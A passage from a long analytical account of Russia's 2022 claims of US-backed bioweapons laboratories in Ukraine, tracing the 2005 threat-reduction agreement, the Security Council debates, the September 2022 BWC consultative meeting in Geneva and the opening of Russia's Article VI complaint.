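The accusations against Georgia had centred on one building, the Lugar Center. In Ukraine the same American programme had helped dozens of laboratories, and after Russia invaded in February 2022, its troops occupied several of them. Russia could now point to real germs and paperwork, although much of the latter had been public for years.

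### The agreement of 2005

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left collections of dangerous germs in badly guarded institutes. One was the Central Sanitary and Epidemiological Station in Kyiv, which US senators Richard Lugar and Barack Obama toured on 29 August 2005. *U.S., Ukraine sign pact on germ threat* (Zeleny, 2005) describes viruses kept there behind thin padlocks or no lock at all. According to the *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2005) from Lugar's office, the station held anthrax, cholera, diphtheria, typhoid and brucellosis, and its scientists had been earning $100 a month.

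Officials signed an agreement at the station that day. The partners were the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry. Ukraine had put the agreement off for years, reportedly because it did not want to seem too close to the United States. The text is available as the US Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Ukraine* (2005). Its main terms are:

- The Pentagon gives up to $15 million in equipment, training and services, free of charge, starting with institutes in Lviv, Odesa and Kyiv.
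- Ukraine uses this help only to stop dangerous germs, technology and expertise from spreading.
- The health ministry gathers its dangerous pathogens in a few secure laboratories.
- Ukraine shares data on outbreaks, and sends the United States copies of the strains it requests, for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".
- The Americans may audit the work and take part in it.

The transfer of strains sounds the worst, because a foreign military was asking for samples of dangerous germs and a suspicious reader could easily imagine it wanted them for weapons. The stated aim was better tests and treatments for people in both countries, and the agreement limits the transfers in the same words that Article I of the BWC uses for lawful work. The Pentagon was involved because it ran the Cooperative Threat Reduction program.

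Even friendly reporters described the deal loosely. Zeleny wrote that it would let the United States help protect "Ukraine's biological weapons". Ukraine had old collections of germs, some left over from the Soviet weapons programme, but no biological weapons.

### The laboratories and what was public

By March 2022 the Pentagon had spent about $200 million, far more than the original limit, on 46 laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. It gave these figures on 11 March in a fact sheet, *The Department of Defense's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*. Ukraine owned and ran all the sites. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), which managed the programme for the Pentagon, said they served the health and agriculture ministries. It also gave Ukraine's defence ministry three mobile laboratories for diagnosing disease.

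The laboratories kept pathogens for ordinary reasons. Some of the diseases these cause occur naturally in Ukraine, and others could arrive from abroad. To recognise cholera, for example, a laboratory needs known samples to check its tests against, and older strains help it work out where a new one came from. The World Health Organization's rules require member countries to be able to detect such outbreaks.

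Most of this was public long before the war. Zanders points out that the website of the US embassy in Kyiv described projects, their funding and the companies involved. So did the website of the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, an international body that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Members of Congress had discussed the funding in open hearings, Ukraine had explained its work on highly contagious pathogens in papers for BWC meetings, and the scientists had published results. In 2005 the Arms Control Association reported that Ukrainian pathogens would go to American laboratories.

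Until 2014, Russia also sat on the board of a sister centre, founded in Moscow, which funded biological projects in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Armenia. A second Pentagon fact sheet, *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts with Ukraine*, notes that Russia repeatedly approved projects of the type it later denounced, and often took part in them.

The one real gap was that America's annual confidence-building reports did not cover its projects abroad, as Russia complained. The United States described them instead in its reports on peaceful cooperation under Article X. Readers could find the information, but had to look in several places.

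### From a website to the Security Council

Zanders found one of the earliest accusations in an online article of October 2013. It attacked plans for a high-containment laboratory at Merefa, near Kharkiv, claiming that the laboratory was part of an American network collecting germs for a weapons programme. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the Bulgarian journalist Dilyana Gaytandzhieva published several pieces with copies of documents that Russia later used in its official case. Zanders thinks that some of these documents may have come from the anti-plague station in Simferopol, which Russia controlled by then.

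China joined in the accusations before the invasion. In October 2021 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers alleged that the United States had more than 200 "opaque and non-transparent" laboratories abroad, according to a timeline in *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a brief from the Bioweapons Disinformation Monitor. On 4 February 2022 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement in Beijing. In *Biological weapon allegations*, Lentzos quotes its claim that American and allied "bioweapons activities" raised serious concerns about compliance with the BWC. The two presidents asked for proper reports on military biological work abroad and for new talks on a verification protocol. These requests were reasonable enough, but the statement treated the bioweapons activities as an established fact.

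Russia invaded on 24 February, and the hashtag #USBiolabs began trending on Twitter the same day. On 6 March the Russian defence ministry said it had found traces of an "emergency clean-up" of a military biological programme. On 10 March its spokesman, Igor Konashenkov, said the purpose of Pentagon-funded research in Ukraine was the "stealthy spread of deadly pathogens", as NDTV reported in *US Accused By Russia For Funding Biological Weapons Research in Ukraine* (2022). At a separate briefing that day, the ministry said the Americans wanted germs that could target specific ethnic groups.

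Russia took the accusation to the Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. At the first meeting Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine. She repeated this a week later and added that the UN had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. American officials often quoted the first part of her answer. The second part also matters, because the UN could not clear anyone without investigating.

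Most members dismissed the charge, but their responses varied. According to a United Nations summary of the 18 March meeting, Ghana's delegate said that only an internationally recognised body could reach a conclusion about Ukraine's programme, and Brazil's delegate wanted an impartial authority to examine the evidence. China's delegate urged the countries named in the Russian papers to answer the questions, saying this was not "too much to ask".

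### The claims and the papers behind them

Russia kept adding to its accusations. In late March its defence ministry named Hunter Biden, the American president's son, and the financier George Soros. In May it said that Democratic Party leaders had used the programme to raise campaign money and that Pfizer and Moderna were also involved, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads conspiracy about U.S. bioweapons in Ukraine*. Russia did, however, offer documents for its central claims.

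The claim about birds and bats rested on two research projects, UP-4 and P-781. The Russian Federation's *Questions to the United States regarding compliance with the obligations* (2022), a paper for the Geneva meeting that September, says the scientists were studying whether migratory birds could spread influenza and Newcastle disease, a disease of poultry, and whether bats could spread plague, coronaviruses and other infections. It adds that the animals "can be considered as delivery means". But wild birds do carry influenza across borders, which is why veterinary services track it, and Lugar's office had announced in 2005 that the programme would expand such work in Odesa. Birds would also make a poor weapon for Ukraine, since nobody can keep an infected flock from landing on Ukrainian farms.

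Russia's evidence on insects was an American patent, granted in 2015, for a drone that releases infected mosquitoes. The patent is openly hostile in purpose and discusses sickness as a military tool. Russia argued that the mosquito container must exist because American law requires a full description of the machine. The law does require a description detailed enough to build from, but inventors do not have to build anything, and a patent does not mean that the government wants the invention. Russia's paper also gives no evidence connecting the patent with Ukraine.

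The evidence for ethnic weapons was weaker still. Konashenkov cited papers on the transfer of Ukrainians' biological samples abroad. In May Russia's UN ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, added that a German military institute had taken 3,500 samples of blood serum in 25 regions of Ukraine. Doctors test serum, the liquid left after blood clots, for antibodies that show which diseases people have been exposed to. It is a poor material for studying genes because most of the DNA in blood is in the cells. Russians and Ukrainians are in any case so closely related that a germ could hardly harm one group and spare the other.

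The charge that Ukraine destroyed evidence was based on a real order. After the invasion, Ukraine's health ministry told laboratories to destroy dangerous samples, and Russia produced a signed record from Mariupol, dated 25 February, that listed cholera, tularaemia and anthrax. The Pentagon said shelling could have released the samples, and the World Health Organization also advised Ukraine to destroy them. A laboratory working on weapons might have destroyed its cultures too, so the order alone does not show whether the charge was true. But a laboratory trying to hide such work probably would not have signed a list of its germs. Mariupol also had a reason unrelated to weapons to collect cholera, since it had an outbreak in 2011.

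Russia stressed that the Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa stored 422 "storage units" of cholera and 32 of anthrax, which it found suspicious in a country without mass outbreaks of either disease. Many of the units were test tubes of the same strain regrown at different times, which is common in such collections. The 2005 agreement had also asked Ukraine to concentrate its pathogens in a few places, so the amounts alone do not show whether the weapons charge was true.

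The record of the May meeting, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), contains several other claims. Ukrainian scientists had tested rivers for cholera, typhoid and hepatitis, and Nebenzia said the results could be used to cause a biological disaster. He also cited a letter in which the Ukrainian side asked a Turkish manufacturer whether its Bayraktar drone could carry equipment to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. This claim deserved an answer, because the BWC bans means of delivery as well as germs. But the letter was an enquiry, and Nebenzia did not mention a pathogen when he described it. He also said that Ukraine had bought more than 50 such devices, but he cited no document for this.

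Another project, UP-8, involved taking blood from volunteers. Its rules required staff to report minor incidents to an ethics committee within 72 hours and serious ones, including deaths, within 24. Nebenzia concluded that the experiments "were originally designed to be fatal", although he acknowledged that the project papers mentioned only standard blood sampling. Research on human volunteers normally has rules of this kind, and a requirement to report deaths does not show that a study is meant to cause them.

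The most awkward papers came from Ukraine's own security service. In reports from 2016 and 2017, its Kherson office warned that the American programme was meant to establish control over Ukrainian microbiology laboratories and might give foreigners access to strategic work. The reports are signs of unease inside Ukraine about the programme. Even in Russia's summary, however, the officers worried about foreign influence and about germs that could serve as weapons, and did not report that anyone was making a weapon.

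### How Russia summarised the 2005 agreement

Russia presented the 2005 agreement as a discovery. On 18 March Nebenzia told the Council that a week earlier the American delegate had been unable to explain it. Russia's paper for Geneva gives the agreement's full title, including the words about preventing proliferation, and summarizes its articles. Readers can check that summary line by line against the agreement's text.

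| Article | Russia's summary | The agreement |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not mentioned | Ukraine may use the help only to stop germs, technology and expertise from spreading |
| III | Help with research, detection and response concerning dangerous pathogens | The same, and also protection of pathogens against "theft or unauthorized use" |
| IV | The United States gets copies of all strains collected in Ukraine | The United States gets the copies it requests, for peaceful purposes |
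| V | Pentagon representatives may take part in all aspects of the work | Much the same |
| VII | Results are "sensitive by default" | Information is confidential only if one side has marked it so |

Russia's most revealing change was in how it quoted Article III. In the original, the words "dangerous pathogens located at the facilities in Ukraine" end a clause about preventing theft. Russia's drafters left out the part about theft and attached those words to the phrase about research. Both quotations are accurate, but together they describe joint research on dangerous pathogens and omit the plan to secure them.

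When describing Article IV, the drafters changed "requested" strains to all strains and left out the limit to peaceful purposes. That limit is the most important wording in the agreement, because under the BWC the purpose of the work determines whether it is legal. They also reversed the rule in Article VII. Their version makes the agreement look like a secret arrangement for shipping a country's germs to a foreign army.

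Russia offered the agreement as evidence of a violation, but it contains no such evidence. Its written promise of peaceful purposes could still be a cover story, and the agreement does not prove that everyone kept to it. Careless drafting might explain one of these changes, but it is harder to believe that it explains all of them, since each makes the agreement look worse and the drafters had the text in front of them.

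The Tanzanian newspaper *The Citizen* also misread the agreement. Its article *US has funded Ukraine bio weapon research since 2005* called it a $15 million deal to support biological weapon research. The agreement's title does include the words "Development of Biological Weapons", but they refer to what the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Nuland's answer and the spread of the story

On 8 March 2022, two days after the Russian announcement, Senator Marco Rubio asked Victoria Nuland, a senior State Department official, whether Ukraine had chemical or biological weapons. She replied that Ukraine had "biological research facilities". She said the United States was worried that Russian troops might seize them and was helping the Ukrainians keep the research materials from Russian forces.

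Her answer was true, and it fits ordinary public health laboratories, where stored anthrax is still dangerous. But Rubio had asked about weapons and she did not say no, so someone unfamiliar with the programme could take her reply as a reluctant yes. Panorama.am's *Russia requests Security Council meeting on US biological activities in Ukraine* (2022), an Armenian report based on the Russian news agency TASS, presented her words and Washington's denials as though they conflicted.

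Two days later Tucker Carlson told Fox News viewers that the Biden administration had admitted to funding "secretive" laboratories in Ukraine, and that a "nutty conspiracy theory" had turned out to be true. His programme had an audience of about 3.4 million, according to *Russia's False Ukraine Biolab Claims Challenge Pentagon and Spark Biden Warning* (Tritten, 2022). In June 2026 Russian state media again claimed that officials had confirmed a conspiracy theory, when Sputnik's *Ukraine's Biolabs* (2026) responded to a US intelligence release. That release did not even mention American funding, according to *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'* (Raymond, 2026).

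Chinese officials took up the story the same week. Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 8 March that the United States had 336 biological laboratories in 30 countries and called on it to disclose what they did. This let China support Russia without vouching for any particular Russian document. By 2 May the State Department had published a separate fact sheet on China's part in the campaign. Hashtags and viewing figures show how widely the story spread, though many of the people who saw it may not have believed it.

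American officials had explained the programme in fact sheets and videos as early as January, before the invasion, but their spoken answers were often worse. On 10 March Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, told senators she thought the government provided assistance with biosafety in Ukraine, "or at least has in the past". She sounded unsure, although the programme's founding agreement was public. The Pentagon published its fact sheet on the programme's funding and number of sites the next day.

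Other officials made denials that were too broad. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Security Council on 18 March, "There are no such labs, not near Russia's border, not anywhere." She meant weapons laboratories, and went on to say that the United States proudly supported Ukraine's public health facilities. Her Albanian colleague spoke of "non-existent laboratories" and said the American programmes did not exist either. To contradict these statements, Nebenzia needed only to show that Ukraine had laboratories and that the United States funded them, which he could do with public documents.

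He also used the military connection, saying that the United States was really helping Ukraine's defence ministry and not the health ministry, as it claimed. The Pentagon had disclosed a week earlier that it had given the defence ministry mobile laboratories, but Americans usually described the programme as public health work. On 6 April the American and British delegations stayed away from an informal Council meeting that Russia hosted on the subject. They may have wanted to deny it an audience, but their absence let Nebenzia say in May that they had refused to answer.

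Clearer answers would probably not have stopped Russia, which had been making such charges for years and had announced its latest alleged find before Nuland spoke. But they might have influenced Americans who first heard of the laboratories that week.

Western governments, for their part, suspected that Russia was preparing to use a chemical or biological weapon and blame Ukraine. Nuland, Thomas-Greenfield and President Biden all warned of this in some form. No Russian biological attack followed. The warning was a forecast, so it was not a false accusation in the same sense, but it was also based on a guess about the other side's intentions.

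On 13 June Russia sent the United States a diplomatic note asking it to answer "questions" about the laboratories. The United States replied ten days later that the note contained no questions, only assertions and misreadings of public documents. Russia did not consider this a substantive reply, and on 29 June it asked for a consultative meeting under Article V.

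## The consultative meeting in Geneva, September 2022

The Trench reports that when Russia requested the meeting on 29 June through the United Kingdom, one of the treaty's depositaries, it said that consultations with the United States and Ukraine had brought no replies. Zanders found no sign that Russia had approached Ukraine, and its exchange with the United States consisted mainly of the note of 13 June, which set a ten-day deadline. The United States replied on time but complained that the attached documents were "unreadable or virtually unreadable". It asked for legible copies and promised an answer within 30 days of receiving them. Russia refused on 28 June, the day before it requested the meeting.

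Lentzos and Littlewood (2022) found the order of events odd. Governments generally see Article V as a step to try before going to the Security Council, but Russia had already been to the Council three times. The Council had mostly heard speeches, though, while the Geneva meeting would give other governments' experts several days to read and reply to Russia's papers.

### From the request to the closing session

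Russia had wanted the meeting to start on 18 July, but the member states held their informal meeting on 27 July, chaired by the British ambassador Aidan Liddle, and settled the arrangements. They agreed to use the rules of procedure of the 2016 review conference and to meet in private, without a broadcast or summary records, though any government could have its papers published on the convention's website.

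Choosing a chair was delicate because the convention has no system for rotating the job among its regional groups. The members settled on György Molnár, the Hungarian ambassador. Hungary had presided over the previous review conference, just as Britain had presided over the one before the 1997 meeting on Cuba, which had a British chairman.

The meeting opened on 26 August with a short procedural session, which UNODA (2022), the UN's disarmament office, had announced would have no interpreters. Three days later the United States, Ukraine and eight other countries issued a joint statement in praise of the American threat reduction programme. The delegates then reconvened for the real business:

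- **5 September:** They elected Molnár, and Russia presented its case. Ukraine and the United States began their replies.
- **6 September:** The replies continued, and all three delegations made further statements.
- **7 September:** Forty-two member states gave their views, as did Syria, which has signed the convention but not ratified it. Russia, Ukraine and the United States could then respond.
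- **8 September:** The UN had a holiday, but separate talks with the Russians and the Americans went on.
- **9 September:** The meeting adopted its report and closed.

Eighty-nine member states took part, fewer than half of the total, according to the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022).

A senior diplomat told Zanders that the proceedings were ugly and that the Russians kept interrupting other speakers, especially when they mentioned the war. Zanders has long advised the Belgian and EU delegations, and his sources are anonymous, so this is one side's account. He also reports that Russia kept raising new issues while Ukraine and the United States were answering the ones they knew about.

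On 5 September, the first day of argument, the Russians had also begun looking for co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome. According to the US State Department's spokesman, Price (2022), in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, this was before the American and Ukrainian presentations had started. Diplomats often draft statements early, but Russia could hardly have known that the answers were unsatisfactory before hearing them.

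### Russia's case

Russia said it had more than two thousand pages of documents. By Lentzos's account, it concentrated on four issues in Geneva: the germ collections, the Pentagon's funding, a Turkish drone and an American patent. Hunter Biden, George Soros and the ethnic weapons were not among them.

Russia accused Ukraine of violating Article I by stockpiling germs of types and in amounts that no peaceful purpose could justify. Its case against the United States relied heavily on Article IV, which obliges each member to prohibit and prevent banned activities on its territory and anywhere else under its control.

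Russia's case in Geneva was better than the version on Russian television. The US defence department had paid for work in dozens of laboratories, and Ukraine's defence ministry had taken part. The programme had given germs that could serve as weapons priority over the diseases that were making most Ukrainians ill. One institute kept hundreds of cholera strains, and Ukrainian government inspectors had seen no evidence that it needed so many tubes of them. The Americans could ask for samples and restrict the results. The US government had also granted an American inventor a patent on a machine for infecting soldiers. Each of these facts might have an innocent explanation, but a suspicious neighbour could reasonably ask for one.

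### The collection in Odesa

The most useful evidence against Ukraine came from its own health ministry, whose inspectors visited the Mechnikov Anti-Plague Institute in Odesa on 27 and 28 December 2018. According to the Russian Federation's *Questions to Ukraine regarding compliance with obligations* (2022), they counted 654 strains in the national collection:

| Disease | Strains |
|---|---|
| Cholera | 422 |
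| Tularaemia | 189 |
| Anthrax | 32 |
| Brucellosis | 11 |

Another 596 items, including viruses, were kept in freezing containers outside the collection. The institute had no records of the strains' actual condition and could not justify keeping so many tubes of the same strains. It had done only three studies in 2018, and only one, on tularaemia, had used the live cultures. The inspectors found no report on any 2017 research using the collection. Russia asked what the institute had been doing with the strains.

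Ukraine brought staff from the institute to Geneva, along with a deputy health minister and veterinary scientists. The Odessa Journal's *Ukraine resolutely debunks russian insinuations regarding the creation of biological weapons* (2022) reports that the delegation answered in general terms, saying that Ukraine had never made or intended to make biological weapons and that its laboratories served only public and animal health.

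British government experts went into more detail. In *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting, September 2022*, a statement delivered on 7 September, Liddle (2022) said on their behalf that the numbers were what one would expect. Ukraine had recorded 32 incidents of anthrax infection between 1997 and 2022 and a cholera epidemic in 1994 and 1995. A country may also keep strains to take part in international research or to prepare for diseases that could arrive from elsewhere. Britain was supporting Ukraine in the war, so its experts were hardly neutral, but anyone can check their points against Russia's papers.

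Liddle also called Russia's term "storage unit" ambiguous and misleading, and he was right. In its questions to the United States, Russia counted 422 storage units of cholera, but in its questions to Ukraine it counted 422 cholera strains and 497 storage units. Russia then asked Ukraine to explain "more than two thousand storage units". Its own figures reach that total only if the strains are added to the units, which probably counts much of the collection twice.

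Liddle's reply did not deal with the missing records, which were the most awkward part of the inspection. They suggest bad management, but that is weak evidence of a weapons programme, since people making a weapon would want to know whether their strains were still alive. Part of the collection had come from a defunct Odesa company and had been used to make diagnostic or immunological products. In 2002 the institute and the company had planned to check whether this material was worth keeping, but the inspectors found that nobody had done so. Russia included that detail in its own paper, although it makes it look more as if the institute had inherited the stock than collected it for weapons.

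### The choice of diseases

Russia devoted a separate paper to Ukrainian public health. *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022) described 35,000 cases of measles in ten months of 2018, the return of polio, and high rates of HIV and drug-resistant tuberculosis. Russia asked why Ukraine had paid so much attention to anthrax and other especially dangerous germs when so many children lacked basic vaccinations.

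The 2005 agreement largely answers this. A programme meant to stop the spread of germs that could be used as weapons would naturally concentrate on those germs. Other donors helped with vaccines. The Russian paper itself mentions that UNICEF bought 3.3 million doses of polio vaccine with Canadian money and delivered them.

In its questions to both accused countries, Russia treated the cholera stock as suspicious because Ukraine had seen no recent mass outbreaks. Yet in the health paper it described cholera as one of Ukraine's most urgent problems, with 54 cases in Mariupol in 2011 and the bacterium found in seawater, fish and shrimp. Russia added there that low case numbers for anthrax and tularaemia might reflect the collapse of Ukraine's disease surveillance. If so, Ukraine had good reason to accept foreign help with surveillance.

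Russia had a better question about glanders, a disease of horses that can also kill people. It said Ukraine had never recorded a case, yet the Pentagon had paid for a project on it. A country may want to be able to recognise a dangerous disease before it arrives, as Liddle argued in general terms, but that does not explain the choice of glanders. Russia confused the question by identifying the project as TAP-6, which it had described a few paragraphs earlier as a study of swine fever in wild boar.

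### The Pentagon, the samples and the secrecy

The Russian Federation's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) argues that the US agreement with Ukraine's health ministry was a front for cooperation between the two countries' militaries. It cites a 2018 plan under which the Pentagon's threat reduction agency would fund 30 facilities of Ukraine's defence ministry in 14 places. Russia's other paper for the United States, however, describes the 30 simply as Ukrainian laboratories and names military ones in only four cities.

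The American delegation replied that Article X of the convention, on peaceful cooperation, encourages such work. According to Quinn's *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges* (2022), it also reminded Russia that Russia had been a founding partner in the threat reduction programmes and had ended the cooperation only in 2014. Canada added that it had supported projects in Russian laboratories, some of which had been part of the Soviet weapons programme.

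Russia's earlier participation makes it hard to treat military funding as a sign of guilt, though it does not prove that the Ukrainian projects were innocent. The treaty allows protective research, and armies have good reason to study diseases their soldiers might catch. Russia would have needed a document showing a hostile purpose, but the papers it quoted on the Pentagon's role do not show one.

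The Article IV paper was more careful than the other papers about the transfer of samples. It acknowledged that Ukraine had to send strains only when the Americans asked for them, and that results "may" be restricted. It argued hypothetically that the agreement would open the way to a violation if the Americans chose strains for their virulence or resistance to antibiotics, but it gave no example of such a request.

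They ended with two questions for the United States: why did Ukraine have to centralise its collections and send strains abroad, and why could the results be confidential? The agreement's text partly answers the first, because fewer storage sites are easier to guard against theft. The question about confidentiality was fair. Allowing either side to restrict information does not show that anyone hid weapons research, but a complete reply would have to include what the two governments had restricted and why.

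The same paper quotes the Kherson office of Ukraine's security service at greater length than before. Its officers had worried that foreigners might use data from the American programme for "accusing our country of involvement in the development of biological weapons". Russia quoted this warning in its case against the United States the same week it accused Ukraine of breaking the ban.

### Birds, bats and a Turkish drone

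Russia claimed that scientists had studied birds and bats as a means of delivering biological weapons. As evidence, it supplied a preliminary research proposal from a veterinary institute in Kharkiv and a presentation slide about bats in Ukraine and Georgia. The British experts found nothing in either that pointed to weapons. They noted that scientists in many countries, including Russia, do similar studies. The Americans said the two bird projects collected data on avian diseases as part of a long-term effort, encouraged by the World Health Organization, to understand how bird flu spreads.

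In May, Russia's UN ambassador had cited a Ukrainian enquiry about whether a Turkish Bayraktar drone could carry equipment to spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. But according to Liddle, Russia produced a letter about export controls in which the manufacturer, Baykar, said the drones did not have this capacity. Russia also claimed to have found drones with 30-litre tanks in Ukraine. To the British, these looked like crop-spraying drones made by the Chinese company DJI.

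### The mosquito patent

Most of the evidence in Geneva concerned work that could have served peaceful or hostile ends, but the mosquito-carrying drone in US patent 8,967,029 had only a hostile use. Its inventor wrote of agents that could "wipe out 100 percent of the enemy troops", and building the drone for that use would break Article I.

Russia had not connected the patent with Ukraine, but its point about Article IV did not require it to. Russia was asking why a government that must prevent the development of such weapons on its territory was granting patents on them.

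Russia asked about three American patents altogether. According to Quinn, the United States answered that granting a patent breaks neither the BWC nor the treaty on chemical weapons, because a patent does not authorise anyone to make the invention. It only lets the owner legally stop others from doing certain things with it. The United States added that several countries, including Russia, had issued similar patents, and suggested further talks on how to identify and handle such patent applications.

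This is a good answer to the charge of a violation, because a government does not develop a weapon by granting a patent that describes one. It is a weaker answer to the question of prevention, since a patent also publishes the idea and rewards the inventor with a property right. The United States more or less conceded that patent offices could do better when it proposed talks on best practice. Of all Russia's questions, the one about patents most clearly lacked a full public answer, and Russia should have answered it as well.

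Russian troops held the sites of several public health laboratories in Ukraine, and Ukraine had repeatedly asked where the biological materials from them were and what condition they were in. Ukraine's delegate later complained at the United Nations that Russia had never replied.

### How the states lined up

Lentzos sorted the governments by reading their national and group statements, press releases and other documents. In total, 65 states expressed a view, including the three in the dispute. Apart from the United States and Ukraine, she counted as follows:

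| Position | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged a violation | 1 | Russia |
| Supported Russia's use of the procedure or thought it had raised questions to answer | 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
| Rejected the allegations | 42 | Among them Norway, Switzerland and the 35 states behind the EU statement |
| Supported the treaty and the consultations without taking a side | 12 | Among them Chile and South Africa |
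| Attended but published no view | 25 | Among them Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates |

The number of member states that spoke on 7 September was also 42, but this is a coincidence. The two groups differ because the Czech Republic spoke for the whole European Union and several other countries.

Zimbabwe co-sponsored Russia's statement and the EU statement covered Croatia and Greece, but the final report does not list any of the three as participants. Probably a few more than 25 delegations therefore attended the meeting without publishing a view.

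No other government formally accused the United States or Ukraine of breaking the treaty. China came closest. Its ambassador, Li Song, attached a list of questions to his speech, urged the Americans to answer Russia more fully, and supported taking the matter further. Syria, which Russia had defended for years over chemical weapons, praised the Russian presentations as professional and said that nobody had seriously tried to answer them. Iran defended Russia's right to call the meeting and asked the Americans to be transparent, but did not sign the joint statement.

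Most of the 42 were blunt. Switzerland was among the gentler ones, and it ended a polite speech by calling Russia's conclusions "neither convincing nor credible". Norway's delegate said that nothing they had heard or read came close to supporting the accusation.

The twelve states in the middle mostly used their speeches to support the treaty and ask for a way to verify that members comply with it. They thought verification would settle the kind of questions Russia was raising. Chile and South Africa also hinted that Russia was misusing Article V.

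Silence is harder to interpret. Lentzos suggests that some governments may have given their views privately and avoided a public quarrel. Iraq and Jordan, for instance, published nothing at the meeting, but a week earlier both had signed the American statement praising threat reduction. The UAE Mission to the UN later cited the meeting as an example of states' commitment to resolving disagreements by consultation, but did not mention who was right.

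Both sides published counts that favoured them. Price announced that more than 35 of the 42 speakers had noted the importance of work like the American programme in Ukraine, a point that was easier to endorse than a verdict on Russia's charge. The Russian Defence Ministry's slides, *U.S. Military Biological Activities* (2023), report that 22 of 43 delegations at the meeting voted in favour or abstained and 21 voted against. The final report records no vote. The ministry seems to have counted speeches as votes and added the neutral states to Russia's supporters to make a narrow majority.

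### Why the meeting reached no finding

Paragraph 10 of the final report reads in full: "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome of the Formal Consultative Meeting." The delegates welcomed the fact that Russia, Ukraine and the United States had "sought to clarify their positions", and noted that the consultation had followed the rules. They adopted the report by consensus, so Russia and the United States both accepted its wording, including paragraph 10.

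A consensus must include the accuser and the accused. The United States and Ukraine would never have accepted a finding that they had broken the treaty, and Russia would not accept a finding that they had complied. The 1997 meeting faced the same obstacle. Zanders writes that more time or expert advice would not have changed its outcome, because Cuba and the United States would both have had to agree to it. He quotes the lawyer Jozef Goldblat, who in 1972 called direct consultation redundant between friendly countries and "inoperative" between countries at war.

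The rules allowed a vote as a last resort, but even a motion to reject the charge would have struggled to pass. It needed a majority of the states taking part, or 45 of the 89. Adding the United States and Ukraine to Lentzos's 42 states gives 44, and at least two of those are not on the list of participants. The motion's supporters would have had to win over several governments that had carefully avoided taking a side. A motion to condemn the United States and Ukraine would have had no chance.

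The meeting could not have investigated much. It had no inspectors, and the delegates had to judge papers that one army said it had captured from the other side. They could decide whether those papers supported the charge, and most of those who gave an opinion thought they did not. Establishing that no weapons work had taken place anywhere in Ukraine would have required inspections, and even inspectors would have faced the problem that a freezer of samples in a legitimate laboratory can look like part of a weapons programme.

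### What the meeting achieved and what it gave Russia

The best result of the meeting was the documents it made public. Think Global Health counted at least 71, including 36 individual or joint statements by governments, whereas hardly anything from the Cuban consultation of 1997 is public. Without them, outsiders could not compare Russia's two versions of the cholera figures or look up what Baykar wrote. But there are no summary records, so nobody outside the room can check exactly what the delegates said in reply to one another. Think Global Health wanted the members to publish a full account of the debate and the evidence, so that no government could misrepresent them later.

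The meeting also made vague accusations specific. In the Security Council, Russia's ambassador could move quickly between claims about rivers, drones and blood samples. In Geneva, technical experts had time to go through the documents one at a time, and Russia's case weakened as they did. Hardly any states joined Russia, and even the eight that gave it some support said only that it had asked questions.

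Russia kept the United States and Ukraine on the defensive for a week, with no visible harm to itself. Liddle complained that a "parade of nameless individuals" had presented misquoted public documents and pictures copied from Wikipedia, but the treaty still entitled Russia's claims to a hearing. One of the diplomats who spoke to Zanders thought Russia had no interest in the answers and mainly wanted to justify the war.

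Such accusations can do harm even when few governments believe them. Canada (2022) told the meeting that it had planned to build a laboratory for human and animal health in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, in a $60 million project. In 2011, after five years of cooperation, protesters denounced the project as a "Laboratory of Death" and accused Canada of planning to develop weapons there. Canada suspected that the protesters had foreign backers but did not name any. It gave up the laboratory and moved this type of work out of Central Asia. Its delegate asked which country would want to help a partner's laboratories if it could expect similar treatment.

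The lack of a finding also helped Russia. On the last day Belarus presented the statement the Russians had been circulating since Monday, now with eight sponsors. In the version Russia reissued in October, the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022), the sponsors declared that questions about American military biological activities in Ukraine "still remain unresolved". They did not claim that anyone had broken the treaty, which presumably made the text easier to sign. Konstantin Vorontsov, who led the Russian delegation, went further and said that the overwhelming majority of Russia's claims had gone unanswered.

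The Americans and the British had replied to Russia's main concerns, the Americans on the patents, the birds and the 2005 agreement, and the British on the germ collection and the drone. Russia was entitled to find these replies inadequate, and on the patents it had a point. But an accuser who treats every unsatisfactory answer as no answer can keep a question open indefinitely, and a report without a finding leaves others no official text to cite against the accuser. In December 2024 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) still maintained that the concerns it had raised at the meeting had "not received a response".

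Vorontsov had already called for the use of Article VI. On 13 September, four days after the meeting closed, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov told reporters that it would be "wrong to confine ourselves to consultations", according to the Russian news agency TASS.

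## The complaint to the Security Council, October and November 2022

In October, Russian delegates told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that the answers in Geneva had not been exhaustive and that Russia might "engage the entire toolbox envisaged by the Convention", according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. That included Article VI, which allows a country to complain to the Security Council and which no country had used in the treaty's 47 years.

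### The letter and the draft resolution

On 24 October Vasily Nebenzia, Russia's UN ambassador, sent the complaint to the Council's president. He wrote that Ukraine and the United States had not given the "necessary explanations" and accused both of breaking the convention. The complaint and its attachments ran to about 310 pages. Lentzos found that they contained the same evidence Russia had presented in Geneva a few weeks earlier.

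Nebenzia also attached a draft resolution. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) summarises its terms:

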